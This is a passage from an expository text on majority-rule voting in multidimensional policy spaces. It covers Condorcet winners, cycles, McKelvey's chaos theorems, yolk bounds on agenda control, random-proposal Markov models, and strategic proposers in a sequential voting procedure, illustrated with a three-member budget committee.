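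If ideal points are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, exact opposites are so rare that the probability of an unbeaten point is zero for an odd number of voters in a plane, or any number in three or more dimensions. Tovey (2010), in *The Probability of Majority Rule Instability in the 2D Euclidean Model*, works out the remaining case, an even number of voters in a plane. Four voters always have an unbeaten point. If one ideal point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, that ideal point is unbeaten. Otherwise, the unbeaten point is where the two diagonals cross. With more voters, the ideal points on the two sides of a turning line have to alternate perfectly, and Tovey's argument bounds the chance of this at 2 · *m*!/*m*^*m* for 2*m* voters. The bound is about 44 percent for six voters, 3 percent for 12 (Tovey's text says 2), and less than 0.1 percent for 20.

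With an even number of voters, an unbeaten point can survive small changes in ideal points because half of the voters are not a majority. Suppose five people have ideal points at the corners of a regular pentagon and a sixth has one at its centre. The sixth person's ideal point stays unbeaten when everyone's ideal point moves slightly, but some nearby proposals tie with it three to three. In VRP, ties go to the proposal, so one of these proposals could still replace it.

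Theorists have proposed other conditions besides single-peakedness that rule out cycles, most of them for finite lists of options. Kramer (1973), in *On a Class of Equilibrium Conditions for Majority Rule*, found that with smooth preferences on several dimensions, these conditions fail as soon as tastes differ even modestly. He concluded that for most purposes they are probably not much weaker than complete unanimity.

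### Three yes-or-no rules

The same problem occurs when each issue is a yes-or-no choice. Suppose five members of an online community are deciding whether to adopt each of three rules. We can write a package as three digits, with 1 for each rule adopted and 0 for each rule rejected. The members' ideal packages are 100, 010, 001, 111 and 111, and each member prefers whichever of two packages differs from their ideal on fewer rules.

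Each rule has a majority of three to two, made up of the one member who wants only that rule and the two who want all three. If the community votes on each rule separately, all three pass. But in a vote between the full package (111) and no rules (000), 000 wins three to two, because each of the first three members disagrees with 111 on two rules and with 000 on only one. These three members are a majority, although each is in the minority on two of the three rules.

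There is no Condorcet winner among the eight packages. A majority always favors adding a missing rule, so every package that lacks a rule loses to the same package with that rule added. The package with all three rules, 111, loses to 000, which has none. In a sequential pairwise procedure, sincere voters could therefore move from 000 to 100, then to 110, then to 111, and back to 000.

Voting on one rule at a time would avoid the cycle, but only because voters would never choose directly between 000 and 111.

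### One dominant dimension

A group can have a Condorcet winner on several dimensions if only one of them really matters. If all ideal points lie on one line through the plane, as they would if people wanted half a million less for parks for every extra million they wanted for roads, the median point on that line beats every other option, including those off the line. There is also a Condorcet winner if everyone cares about roads first and considers parks only when choosing between options with the same roads budget. That winner combines the median roads budget with the median parks budget.

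Feld and Grofman's *Partial single peakedness* mentions a shared, usually ideological continuum of this kind as one proposed reason why people rarely observe cycles.

Even when one dimension nearly dominates, the committee has no Condorcet winner. As long as parks count at all, the three members' ideal points still form a triangle, only a flatter one. But the failure of the median argument becomes less serious. Suppose a difference of 10 on parks matters as much as a difference of 1 on roads. Members 1 and 3 want opposite changes to the roads budget and already have what they want on parks, so any proposal that beats (0, −9) needs member 2's vote. Member 2 likes the roads budget as it is, but would accept a change of less than 2.6 in return for more parks. When the two budgets count equally, a proposal can beat (0, −9) while changing the roads budget by up to about 22.5.

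### City-block distance

The result also depends on how people combine differences on separate issues. City-block distance adds them up, like the length of a walk through a grid of streets. From member 1's ideal point, (0, −9) is 15 away and (−3, −5) is 12 + 4 = 16 away, so member 1 now votes against the proposal and the pair of medians survives. For somebody who is already 15 off on roads, being 4 off on parks raises the straight-line distance only from 15 to 15.5, while city-block distance rises by the full 4.

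On two dimensions, with an odd number of voters who all measure distance this way, the pair of medians is always the Condorcet winner. *Collective choice with known preferences* proves it as follows. Suppose the rival option is higher on both issues. If it is further from the median on parks than on roads, the majority of voters at or below the parks median lose more on parks than they could gain on roads. The same argument works with the issues reversed. If the rival is equally far from the median on both issues, everyone at or below both medians prefers the medians, and only people above both can prefer the rival. Since a majority is at or below the median on each issue, the first group outnumbers the second, so the medians win.

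The Condorcet winner here, (0, −9), is not the ideal point of anyone on the committee. By contrast, in an odd-sized group with Euclidean preferences, a Condorcet winner must be some member's ideal point.

In 1971, Rae and Taylor claimed that the result held on any number of dimensions. Six years later, Kats and Nitzan corrected them in *More on Decision Rules and Policy Outcomes*, noting that the proof works for two dimensions but the result is false for three or more. The three-rule example illustrates this failure, because the number of rules on which two packages differ is the city-block distance between them.

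Humphreys and Laver (2009), in *Spatial Models, Cognitive Metrics, and Majority Rule Equilibria*, worked out exactly when the medians win on more dimensions. They then simulated how often this happens, with 500 random groups for each combination of size and dimensions. These are their estimates for groups whose opinions on different issues are unrelated:

| Voters | 2 dimensions | 3 dimensions | 4 dimensions | 5 dimensions |
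| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 66% | 31% | 11% |
| 9 | 100% | 39% | 6% | 1% |
| 15 | 100% | 25% | 1% | 0% |

A Condorcet winner is somewhat more likely when opinions on different issues are correlated. With seven voters and six dimensions, a correlation of 0.9 between issues raised the chance from below 1 percent to above 5 percent. Under Euclidean preferences, only a perfect correlation makes such a difference.

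Even on two dimensions, the median argument with city-block distance also requires everyone to give the issues the same relative weight. If member 1 counts every million on roads double, (0, −9) is 30 away and the proposal, (−3, −5), is 28 away, so the proposal wins again. Humphreys and Laver estimate that three voters with random weights have a Condorcet winner only one time in nine.

The medians must also be available. The committee has the same cycle among (−3, −5), (2, −4) and (2, −9) under city-block distance as under straight-line distance, but (0, −9) beats all three only under city-block distance. If the committee had to choose from a fixed list of just the first three, there would be no Condorcet winner. For fixed lists in the plane, *The Condorcet Dimension of Metric Spaces* (2024) offers a weaker guarantee under city-block distance: there is always a set of at most three options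 such that no majority prefers some other option to every member of the set.

It is not clear whether people judge political options this way. Humphreys and Laver cite psychological research in which city-block distance best fits how people compare things with clearly separate features. A few studies of voters also favour it over straight-line distance, but Humphreys and Laver regard the question as open. In their simulations with three voters, the share of options that beat the medians shrinks towards zero as the voters' measure of distance approaches city-block distance, so the medians may do reasonably well even if the assumption is only roughly true. But a small share can still include options that are far away.

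### Large electorates

A single voter's shift matters less in a large group, but whether the irregularities average out depends on the distribution of opinions. McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar (1980), in *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions*, extended Plott's condition to a continuum of voters. For any range of directions, as many voters must want to move in those directions as in the opposite ones, though individual voters no longer need exact opposites. A bell-shaped distribution and an even spread over a rectangle both meet this condition at their centres.

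A finite group drawn from such a distribution will come close to having a Condorcet winner. The radius of the yolk, the smallest circle that touches every median line, measures how close. The radius is zero only if all the median lines meet at one point. Miller and Godfrey (2008), in *On the Size and Location of the Yolk in Spatial Voting Games*, collect simulations with ideal points spread evenly over a square with sides of length 10. The average radius was 0.66 for 25 voters, 0.44 for 75, and about 0.175 for groups of 701 to 1,001. In a single group of 2,001 it was about 0.10, or 1 percent of the side of the square.

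But the radius tends to zero only if the distribution has a centre, meaning a point such that every line through it has half of the voters on either side. Many plausible distributions have no centre. Suppose people's ideal budgets for two programmes are independent, and most people want to spend little on each programme while a few want to spend a lot. If both budgets follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, the median for each is about 0.69. Yet about 60 percent of people want to spend more in total than the sum of the medians. A small increase in both budgets would therefore beat the pair of medians by nearly 60 to 40, and adding more voters would not change that. No other point could be a Condorcet winner, because a Condorcet winner has to be the median on each programme.

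Blocs of like-minded voters can have the same effect. If each of the three committee members stood for a bloc of a million voters, (−3, −5) would beat (0, −9) by two million votes to one million.

Even a large electorate that is close to symmetric will almost never have an exact Condorcet winner. The chaos theorems of the 1970s imply that, under Euclidean preferences, even the slightest asymmetry allows some series of majority votes to lead from any option to any other. This series has to be longer and more roundabout the closer the group is to symmetry.

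## How far the outcome can wander, by design and by chance

The committee that sets the roads and parks budgets has no Condorcet winner, so whatever it adopts, some majority would prefer something else. This matters because majority cycles can include very different budgets. McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, proved that if voters have Euclidean preferences on two or more dimensions and no option is unbeaten, some series of majority votes leads from any option to any other. Since another series leads back, any two options in the policy space lie on a common majority cycle.

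McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, reached nearly the same conclusion from much weaker assumptions, without requiring voters to judge options by distance. He assumed only that a tiny change in an option never causes a jump in how much anyone likes it, and that no two voters have identical preferences in any small region. A series of majority votes can then lead from almost any option to almost any other, except in groups that meet extremely restrictive conditions at the edge of the cycle.

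In 1978, between these two papers, Norman Schofield proved a version for smooth preferences. He also gave conditions under which the path can be continuous, so that the group moves to its destination gradually instead of in jumps. Jeffrey Banks later corrected errors in some of Schofield's proofs.

### A path away from the centre

Suppose a chair controls the proposals, knows the three members' ideal points, and wants to spend 40 million more on roads and 20 million less on parks. The members vote sincerely, and the status quo is (0, 0), meaning no change from last year. The chair can get this budget passed in six votes. The last column gives each proposal's distance from a central point of the members' triangle, at about (0, −0.3).

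| Vote | Winning proposal | Supporters | Distance from the centre |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (0, −17) | 1 and 3 | 16.7 |
| 2 | (29, 0) | 2 and 3 | 29.0 |
| 3 | (−29, 33) | 1 and 2 | 44.2 |
| 4 | (−29, −50) | 1 and 3 | 57.5 |
| 5 | (72, 8) | 2 and 3 | 72.5 |
| 6 | (40, −20) | all | 44.6 |

All three members like the final budget less than the one they started with. McKelvey noted in 1979 that this can happen, because a series of majority votes can end almost anywhere, including at options that everybody likes less than some other option.

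The chair finds each of the first five proposals by reflecting the status quo across the line through two members' ideal points and stopping just short of the mirror image. The mirror image is as far from both ideal points as the status quo is, so the proposal is slightly closer to both and wins. In the first vote, the distance for members 1 and 3 falls from 17.5 to 17.0, while member 2's doubles from 17 to 34. Member 2 is on the winning side in the second vote, but its distance falls only from 34 to 33.6. After five votes, the status quo is so far from every member's ideal point that all three accept the chair's budget as an improvement.

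McKelvey's theorems say that such a path exists. They don't say that a committee will follow it, or how many votes it takes.

### The yolk and its bound

How quickly a path can lead outwards depends on the size of the yolk. For three voters, the yolk is the largest circle that fits inside the triangle of their ideal points. The committee's yolk has a radius *r* of about 8.7 and is centred at about (0, −0.3), the point from which the table measures distance.

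An option at distance *d* from the centre of the yolk can lose only to options within *d* + 2*r* of that centre. To see why, let *x* be the status quo, *y* a proposal that beats it, and *L* the distance between the two. Draw the line halfway between *x* and *y*, at right angles to the segment that connects them. A majority of ideal points lies on *y*'s side of this line, so the median line parallel to it must be on *y*'s side too. Every median line touches the yolk, so the yolk's centre is at most *r* away from this one. The centre can therefore lie on *x*'s side of the halfway line, but only by some distance *t* that is no more than *r*. If *D* is the distance from the centre to *y*, Pythagoras' theorem gives

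*D*² − *d*² = 2*Lt* ≤ 2*Lr*.

The direct distance *L* is at most *D* + *d*, the length of the detour through the centre, so dividing both sides by *D* + *d* leaves *D* − *d* ≤ 2*r*. If the centre is on *y*'s side of the halfway line, *y* is closer to it than *x* is, so the inequality already holds.

The argument also works in more dimensions, with hyperplanes instead of lines. Tovey (1992) proves a more general version in *Dynamical Convergence in the Euclidean Spatial Model*. With an odd number of voters, the bound also works in the other direction, so every option closer to the centre than *d* − 2*r* beats the status quo. The chair's last proposal was therefore certain to beat (72, 8), because it was 44.6 from the centre and every option within about 55 wins.

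The committee can move outwards by at most 17.3 in a single vote, so it needs at least five votes to get from (0, 0) to a point 72.5 from the centre. The chair's first five proposals each moved it by between 12 and 17.

If the yolk's radius is zero, the bound implies that no proposal further from the centre than the status quo can pass. If the radius is positive, some such proposal can always pass. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, prove this for an odd number of voters with the same reflections that the chair used. At least three median lines touch the edge of the yolk, and they form a triangle around it. No point can lie beyond all three sides of a triangle, so at least one of these lines has the status quo and the centre on the same side. Reflecting the status quo across that line takes it further from the centre, and a proposal just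 short of the mirror image beats the status quo.

### Limits on the chair

The chair's path requires large changes. The fifth proposal raises the roads budget by 101 million and the parks budget by 58 million. If a rule allowed each proposal to move the budget by a straight-line distance of at most 5, the inequality *D*² − *d*² ≤ 2*Lr* would limit the chair much more. From a status quo 30 from the centre, the next winner could be at most 31.4 from it. The chair would need at least 61 votes to get as far out as (72, 8), as adding up the inequality over a whole path shows. Feld and colleagues conclude more generally that limiting the size of each change makes outward movement especially hard, and harder the further out the group already is.

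Members also have to vote for very small improvements. In each of the first five votes, at least one of the two supporters gets less than 1 closer to their ideal point. Tovey studies voters who support a proposal only if it is closer to their ideal point than the status quo by more than some threshold *e*. If *e* is larger than *r*, at least one option becomes unbeatable. If *e* is larger than 2*r*, majority cycles disappear entirely, and from a status quo at distance *d*, the group reaches an unbeatable option after at most

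(*d* − *r*)/(*e* − 2*r*)

successful proposals, rounded up. For a group with *r* = 0.44, a threshold of 1.5 and a status quo 5 from the centre, that is eight. The committee of three would need a threshold above 17.3, more than half the distance between any two members' ideal points, so this only helps groups with a small yolk.

The order of votes matters too. Parliaments in the British and American tradition normally put the status quo in the last vote, so the outcome has to beat it directly. Under this rule, as Feld and colleagues point out, a chair can do no better than make a single take-it-or-leave-it proposal of their favourite among the options that beat the status quo. The budget of (40, −20) would lose to (0, 0) by three votes to none.

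A chair who must announce the whole list of proposals in advance is also weaker, even if the status quo comes first, because members who know each other's preferences can then vote sophisticatedly. Shepsle and Weingast showed in 1984 that such members never end up with an option that the status quo covers, meaning that the status quo beats that option and everything the option beats. Miller and Godfrey give the corresponding bound as *d* + 4*r*. For the committee, the bound is about 35, so the chair could not have got (40, −20) this way either.

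These limits tighten as the yolk shrinks. In the simulations with ideal points spread evenly over a square, a path from the centre to the nearest edge takes at least 4 votes in a typical group of 25, at least 15 in a typical group of 1,000 and at least 25 in the one group of 2,001. In 670 separate simulations, Miller and Godfrey found that the yolk's radius varies a lot between small groups but hardly at all between large ones. The average radius is therefore a poor guide to any particular small committee. It is also a poor guide to a large group made up of a few blocs, because putting a million voters at each member's ideal point would not change the size of the committee's yolk.

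### Random proposals when there is a Condorcet winner

A chair with a plan is close to the worst case. Now suppose that proposals come from a lottery over the options themselves, with no strategy behind them, and that voters are still sincere. If there are *m* options and one of them is a Condorcet winner, each round has a 1/*m* chance of bringing it to a vote. Once it passes, it stays. The chance that it is the status quo after *T* rounds is therefore at least

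1 − (1 − 1/*m*)^*T*,

and higher if it might have been the status quo from the start.

If each round draws one of 100 options at random, with repeats allowed, the group has about a 63 percent chance of reaching the Condorcet winner within 100 rounds. It would need 299 rounds for a 95 percent chance and 459 for 99 percent. If no option could be drawn twice, the group would be certain to reach the Condorcet winner within 100 rounds. These figures don't depend on the number of dimensions or on how the other options rank against each other, because the Condorcet winner beats all of them.

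On a continuum, an even lottery practically never draws the Condorcet winner, but the group can still get close to it. With Euclidean preferences, as on a line, each new winner is closer to the Condorcet winner than the last, so the final outcome is the closest proposal. Its distance depends heavily on the number of dimensions. Suppose the lottery draws evenly from a ball around the Condorcet winner (an interval on one dimension) and the status quo starts at the ball's edge. After 100 rounds, the outcome is on average 1 percent of the ball's radius from the centre on one dimension, 9 percent on two, 19 percent on three and 60 percent on ten. On ten dimensions, nearly all of the ball's volume is close to its surface, so the lottery rarely draws anything near the centre.

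### Random proposals when there is none

Without a Condorcet winner, the status quo never settles permanently, but we can still measure how much time it spends at each option. If the chance of each possible next status quo depends only on the current one, the series of winners is a Markov chain. In many Markov chains, the share of time spent in each state approaches a fixed value regardless of the starting point. These long-run shares form the stationary distribution.

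In the cycle among A, B and C, for example, each option is the status quo a third of the time if all three are equally likely to be proposed next.

We can picture the process as a random walk along arrows that lead from each option to the ones that beat it. *Iterated Majority Voting*, by Airiau and Endriss, uses this walk to define a solution concept that selects every option with a positive probability of being the status quo in the limit. Airiau and Endriss see some fairness in this because the starting option makes no difference. If there is a Condorcet winner, the walk ends there and the concept selects nothing else. On several dimensions with no Condorcet winner, though, McKelvey's theorem means that the walk can get from anywhere to practically anywhere. The concept would then select nearly every option, so the size of each option's probability matters.

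Ferejohn, McKelvey and Packel (1984), in *Limiting distributions for continuous state Markov voting models*, studied this question for a continuum of options. In their model, a lottery draws each challenger from the win set of the status quo, the options that would beat it. They show that under majority rule with Euclidean preferences, the process always has a limiting distribution, and derive bounds on how strongly it concentrates around a central set. If the group nearly has a Condorcet winner, the distribution is highly concentrated. They conclude that the chaos is real but "not probabilistically significant".

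The yolk's bound explains the pull towards the centre. Suppose the status quo is 20*r* from the centre of the yolk in a plane. Its win set contains every option within 18*r* of the centre and none beyond 22*r*. Even if everything between 20*r* and 22*r* were in the win set, those options would make up only about 21 percent of it. So if the lottery draws evenly from the win set, at least 79 percent of the challengers bring the group closer to the centre. At 10*r*, the figure is at least 59 percent. The pull weakens as the status quo gets closer to the yolk, so the status quo keeps moving around the middle of the space and only occasionally moves far out.

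*A comparison of zero- and minimal-intelligence agendas in majority-rule voting models* (Brewer, Juybari and Moberly, 2024) computes the stationary distribution for the same three ideal points as the committee's. The options are the 25,921 points with whole-number coordinates from −80 to 80 on both dimensions. The paper compares two lotteries, one that draws the challenger from all options, including those that cannot pass, and one that draws only from the status quo and its win set.

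| | All options | Status quo and win set only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of time inside the members' triangle | 67% | 39% |
| Standard deviation on each dimension | about 7.4 | about 10.8 |

The triangle contains only 407 of the options, or 1.6 percent, so both lotteries favour it strongly. It also contains all the reasonable compromises, because for any option outside it there is another that all three members prefer, at least if they can choose any point in the plane. Under both lotteries, the average outcome is close to the middle of the triangle and the most frequent outcome is (0, −1).

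Every proposal on the chair's path from (0, 0) to (72, 8) is on this grid, so either lottery could take the committee there, though it rarely would. Brewer and colleagues find that the long-run probability of an option falls roughly exponentially with its distance from the middle. When the lottery draws from all options, each additional million of distance makes an option nearly 30 percent less likely at around 20 from the middle. At that distance, options past the midpoint between two members are about three times as likely as options past a single member's ideal point. Making the grid larger than 40 in each direction hardly changes the results.

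### Why hopeless proposals help

The lottery does better when most of its proposals are certain to lose. This is because the two lotteries differ only in how long each winner stands. They produce the same series of winners, since whenever the status quo changes, each option in its win set is equally likely to replace it under either lottery.

When (0, 0) is the status quo, only 163 of the 25,921 options would beat it. A lottery over all options draws one of these about once in 159 rounds, so (0, 0) lasts about 159 rounds on average. About 2,800 options would beat (29, 0), so it lasts only about nine rounds on average. Options that are hard to beat last longer under this lottery because more of the proposals against them lose. If the lottery draws only from the status quo and its win set, both (0, 0) and (29, 0) last barely more than one round, because almost every draw is a winning challenger.

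The first lottery's long-run shares can therefore be calculated exactly from the second's, by dividing each option's share by one plus the size of its win set and rescaling the results to add up to 100 percent.

Filtering out proposals that are bound to fail would save the committee many votes, but it would also remove the advantage those proposals give to the options that are hardest to beat. The lottery that Ferejohn, McKelvey and Packel studied filters proposals in this way, so their result does not depend on that advantage.

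The stabilising effect also slows change. If the committee draws from all options and starts at (0, 0), it has a 94 percent chance of still being there after ten rounds. That is fine if the status quo is good. A very bad status quo tends to be replaced quickly; (72, 8), for example, would lose to more than a third of all options. But moving from a mediocre outcome to a good one can take a long time. Brewer and colleagues note that people who vote over days or years may never reach the long run, and suggest that the stationary distribution is more relevant to software agents that vote every few seconds.

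Brewer and colleagues also study three voters who divide 100 units among themselves, and here neither lottery concentrates much. The standard deviation of each voter's share is 19.6 when the lottery draws from all divisions and 21.1 when it draws only from the status quo and its win set. It would be about 24 if all 5,151 possible divisions were equally likely. The reason is that no division is hard to beat. Suppose the voters' shares are *a*, *b* and *c*, adding up to 1. The divisions that give the first two voters more than they have now form a smaller copy of the triangle of all divisions, with sides *c* times as long, and so make up *c*² of the total. The same goes for the other two pairs, and all three voters cannot gain at once. The chance that a random division wins is therefore

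*a*² + *b*² + *c*².

This is 1/3 for an equal split and 1 if one voter has everything. The most stable division lasts only about three times as long as the least stable ones, whereas in the budget example (0, 0) lasts about 17 times as long as (29, 0).

### Voters who make mistakes

In the models so far, a Condorcet winner that passes once stays for good because voters never make mistakes. Okada and Sawa (2020), in *The Evolution of Collective Choice Under Majority Rule*, let each voter choose the wrong option with a small probability in every vote, while random challengers keep coming from a finite list. Every option then becomes the status quo from time to time. An option is stochastically stable if its long-run share of time does not vanish as the probability of a mistake shrinks to zero. Okada and Sawa prove that if there is a Condorcet winner, it is the only stochastically stable option.

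In one example, 25 voters choose among four options, and the Condorcet winner beats each of the others by 13 votes to 12. If every voter errs 1 percent of the time, the Condorcet winner loses any given vote about 11 percent of the time, usually because one of its 13 supporters errs. If all challengers are equally likely, it is the status quo about 73 percent of the time. With an error rate of 0.1 percent, this rises to about 96 percent. The Condorcet winner has this advantage because the group can switch to it from any other option without a mistake, but can switch away from it only if at least one voter errs.

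Okada and Sawa's result also covers stricter rules, up to and including unanimity, although a proposal to adopt the Condorcet winner may then fail even if nobody makes a mistake. In the same example, 12 of the 25 voters like the Condorcet winner least, and all 25 prefer a second option to the remaining two. Under unanimity, the group can get stuck at this second option. Moving from there to the Condorcet winner takes 12 simultaneous mistakes and moving back takes 13, so the Condorcet winner's share of the time approaches 100 percent as mistakes become rarer. But if voters err 1 percent of the time, the chance that 12 particular voters all err in the same vote is about one in 10²⁴, so the group would practically never reach the long run that the theorem describes. Under simple majority, the group only has to wait until the lottery draws the Condorcet winner.

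Okada and Sawa also consider Euclidean preferences in several dimensions, using a large and very fine grid of options. For the committee of three under simple majority, every option within any given distance of the centre is stochastically stable, however large that distance is. This is consistent with the concentration that Brewer and colleagues found, because an option is stochastically stable whenever its long-run share of time doesn't vanish, even if that share is very small. If the committee required unanimity, practically all of the long-run probability would fall inside the members' triangle.

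The voters in these models never look ahead. If voters do look ahead, a Condorcet winner can lose to a lottery even when nobody makes a mistake, as option D did in the three-voter example. More rounds do not necessarily help. In Airiau and Endriss's model, members look ahead, a proposer is drawn at random each round, and the deadline is fixed. In one of their examples, the Condorcet winner is worth 4 to each of three members. But as the deadline moves further away, the members' expected payoffs approach about 4.37, 3.03 and 4.00, whatever the starting option, so the group does not reliably end at the Condorcet winner.

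## Whether strategic proposers still moderate on several dimensions

On a line, most proposers in VRP name the median because they would rather have it for certain than gamble on the next proposer. On several dimensions, the gamble may differ, and there may be no option a proposer can be certain of. Gersbach and Valkanova prove their theorems only for a line and leave more general preferences to future research. Nobody seems to have published an extension yet, but VRP's rules are simple enough that we can work out a few cases directly, still assuming that people's losses are squared distances.

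### Symmetric groups

Suppose first that the ideal points are centrally symmetric around a point *c*, and that the number of voters is odd or very large. Then *c* is the median in every direction, so the option closer to *c* wins any pairwise vote. If the status quo in the last round is at distance *h* from *c*, the last proposer can pass any point within *h* of *c*, and proposes the one closest to their own ideal point.

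Each possible last proposer has an equally likely counterpart who would pick the point directly opposite. The final outcome *X* is therefore *c* on average, and a person with ideal point *θ* has an expected loss of

E|*X* − *θ*|² = |*c* − *θ*|² + E|*X* − *c*|².

As in a symmetric group on a line, the gamble adds uncertainty without changing the average outcome, so everybody would rather have *c* for certain, wherever their ideal point is and however many dimensions there are. Whoever proposes in round *T* − 1 therefore proposes *c*, and it passes. Proposers in earlier rounds can do no better than to propose *c* too, so two rounds are enough.

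The insurance motive gets stronger as dimensions are added. In a group whose ideal points are spread evenly over a ball of radius 1, a person at the edge has a loss of 1 if the outcome is the centre. If this person's own ideal point is left as the status quo for the last round, their expected loss is 1.33 on a line, 1.5 in a plane and 1.83 in ten dimensions. It rises because more of the other people are far from the centre when there are more dimensions.

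The shape of the loss also matters less than it does on a line. If the loss from an outcome at distance *d* is the square root of *d*, everyone on an evenly spread line except the median person would rather gamble. In the disc, the person at the edge expects a loss of about 1.04 from the gamble and 1 from the centre, so they still name the centre. This is because the last proposer can now also move the outcome sideways, which takes it further from this person in either direction. The same is true if the loss is *d* to any positive power, as long as the ideal points are spread equally in all directions, because in a plane the average of such a loss over any circle is at least as large as the loss at the circle's centre.

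The existence of a Condorcet winner does not by itself ensure that strategic proposers moderate, though. Consider the five voters at (0, 0), (−10, 0), (10, 0), (0, −10) and (0, 10), and move the third one to (40, 0). The Condorcet winner is still (0, 0), but the voters are now spread further to the right. Suppose there are two rounds, the status quo is (40, 0), and the voter there is drawn first. If this voter leaves the status quo in place, whoever is drawn in the last round can get their own ideal point, which gives the first voter an expected loss of 1,500. Moving to the Condorcet winner would give a loss of 1,600, so the voter keeps the status quo. Over all possible draws, the procedure therefore misses the Condorcet winner 16 percent of the time. If the voter were at (30, 0), the two losses would be equal.

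### When no proposal is safe

The committee that sets the roads and parks budgets has no Condorcet winner. Suppose that (0, 0) is its status quo in the last round and member 1 proposes. Member 3 is 17.5 from the status quo and will accept anything no further away. Member 1 therefore proposes about (−2.5, −9), on the line between the ideal points of members 1 and 3. Member 3 is indifferent, and the proposal passes because ties go to the proposal. If they didn't, a slightly better offer to member 3 would pass. Member 1's distance from the outcome falls from 17.5 to 12.5, while member 2's rises from 17 to 26.1.

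The committee's triangle is almost equilateral, and for an exactly equilateral one the numbers are simple. Let *R* be the distance from the centre to each ideal point, and let the centre be the status quo in the last round. The proposer then moves the outcome to

(√3 − 1)*R* ≈ 0.73*R*

from their own ideal point. The partner stays at distance *R*, and the third member ends up at about 1.51*R*. The average squared loss rises from *R*² to (3 − √3)*R*², or about 1.27*R*².

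If proposers toss a coin to choose between equally good partners, each member is equally likely to be the proposer, the partner or the one left out. Before the draw, all three would therefore prefer to keep the centre. But they cannot commit to it, and after the draw two of them can always change it.

Earlier rounds cannot prevent this either, because whatever the status quo, the last proposer makes a deal with one partner and the outcome is on an edge of the triangle. The average squared loss from any point is *R*² plus the square of the point's distance from the centre. Every point on an edge is at least *R*/2 from the centre, so the average squared loss is at least 1.25*R*².

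Proposers in the second-to-last round still have a reason to moderate. Suppose member 2 is the second-to-last proposer and the status quo is (72, 8), which is so far out that the last proposer could pass their own ideal point. The table gives each member's expected squared distance from the final outcome for three proposals.

| Proposal | Member 2 | Members 1 and 3, each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 17), member 2's ideal point | 601 | 600 |
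| (0, 0) | 507 | 319 |
| (0, −1) | 272 | 438 |

Member 2 wants 17 million more for parks but does best by proposing a cut of 1 million, or slightly less. The last proposer looks for the partner who needs the smallest concession, which is whichever of the other two members is further from the status quo. If the status quo is (0, 0), member 2 is the closest to it and needs a larger concession, so members 1 and 3 make deals with each other. If it is (0, −1), member 2 is the furthest away, so both of the others would choose member 2. All three members expect to lose about 600 if (72, 8) stays, so they all vote for member 2's proposal.

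Fear of the next proposer brings the committee from a very bad budget to the middle of the triangle, but the last proposer then moves the outcome to an edge. This last step doesn't happen on a line, because nobody can move the outcome away from the median.

In a single vote, a proposer can move the outcome away from the yolk's centre by at most twice the yolk's radius. If the last round starts at the centre, the outcome therefore ends within that distance of it. For the committee, this bound is 17.3, and the actual outcome is about 9 from the centre. For ideal points spread evenly over a 10-by-10 square, the bound averages about 1.3 for groups of 25 and 0.35 for groups of 1,000.

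In groups with a small yolk, people far from the centre also have a reason to propose it. Suppose a large group is spread almost evenly over a disc of radius 1 and its yolk has a radius of 0.05. A person at the edge expects a loss of about 1.5 from proposing their own ideal point, but at most 1.1², or 1.21, from proposing the centre of the yolk. For someone only 0.1 from the centre, the losses are about 0.02 and at most 0.04, so they may lose more by proposing the centre, but their own ideal point is already central. VRP therefore probably ends near the centre in groups that almost have a Condorcet winner. A proof would have to compare the centre with every other proposal, as the August 2026 version does for the median on a line.

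### When everyone knows who proposes last

*Democratic Policy Making with Real-Time Agenda Setting* (Bernheim, Rangel and Rayo, 2002) studies sophisticated voters in a procedure very close to VRP. The main difference is that in its basic model everyone knows the order of proposers from the start, and therefore knows who will propose last. The paper also assumes a finite list of options and no indifference.

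They prove that, however many dimensions the options have, a Condorcet winner is then always the outcome if a majority of the members get to propose, or if it is the favourite of anyone who does. When the order is known, each side of every vote leads to one definite outcome, and the Condorcet winner beats any other. Every proposer can therefore secure it, and will accept nothing worse. Another option could be the outcome only if every proposer preferred it to the Condorcet winner, which is impossible if the proposers are a majority. Bernheim, Rangel and Rayo (2006), in *The Power of the Last Word in Legislative Policy Making*, also find that Condorcet winners prevail when enough members can propose.

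This does not carry over to VRP, because its voters must choose between lotteries. In the earlier example with options A, B, C and D, the Condorcet winner D lost to A because voter 3 hoped to be drawn last and replace A with C. If everyone had known that voter 3 would be last, voters 1 and 2 would have kept D, because choosing A would have led to C. D would also have survived if everyone had known that voter 1 would be last, or that voter 2 would be.

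Knowing the agenda with certainty is much less useful when there is no Condorcet winner. In *Implementation by Agenda Voting*, Horan considers sophisticated voters who know both the agenda and each other's preferences. Without a Condorcet winner, the outcome still comes from the Condorcet set, the smallest set of options in which each member beats every option outside the set. But if all the options on the agenda form a single majority cycle, as options on several dimensions easily can, the Condorcet set includes all of them.

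The last proposer can also have enormous power if members know in advance who it will be. Bernheim and colleagues show this with projects that each benefit one member at everyone's expense. Suppose each of five members has a project that is worth 4 to them and costs every member about 1. Projects 1 and 2 cost slightly less than the rest, and member 5 proposes last. If nothing has passed by then, member 5 will propose projects 1, 2 and 5 together. This package passes because members 1, 2 and 5 each gain about 1, while members 3 and 4 each lose about 3.

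If there is one earlier round, in which member 4 proposes, member 4 cannot get project 4 built but can propose project 5 alone. Members 3 and 4 would then lose about 1 each instead of 3, so they vote for it along with member 5, who gains about 3. Member 5 has no reason to change anything in the last round. The result is member 5's favourite option, and the other four are all worse off than if the group had never met.

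Members 3 and 4 also want insurance, so they accept a small certain loss to avoid a larger one, just as proposers on a line accept the median. But here the safe option is the last proposer's favorite, because it is the only one the last proposer will not try to change. Bernheim and colleagues prove that this favorite wins from any status quo if more than a bare majority of the members get to propose, or if the last proposer also proposes earlier. Giving more members a turn can therefore concentrate power in the last proposer. Bernheim and colleagues also find that the last proposer gets practically everything when members divide a fixed sum, if voters reject any proposal that does not make them strictly better off.

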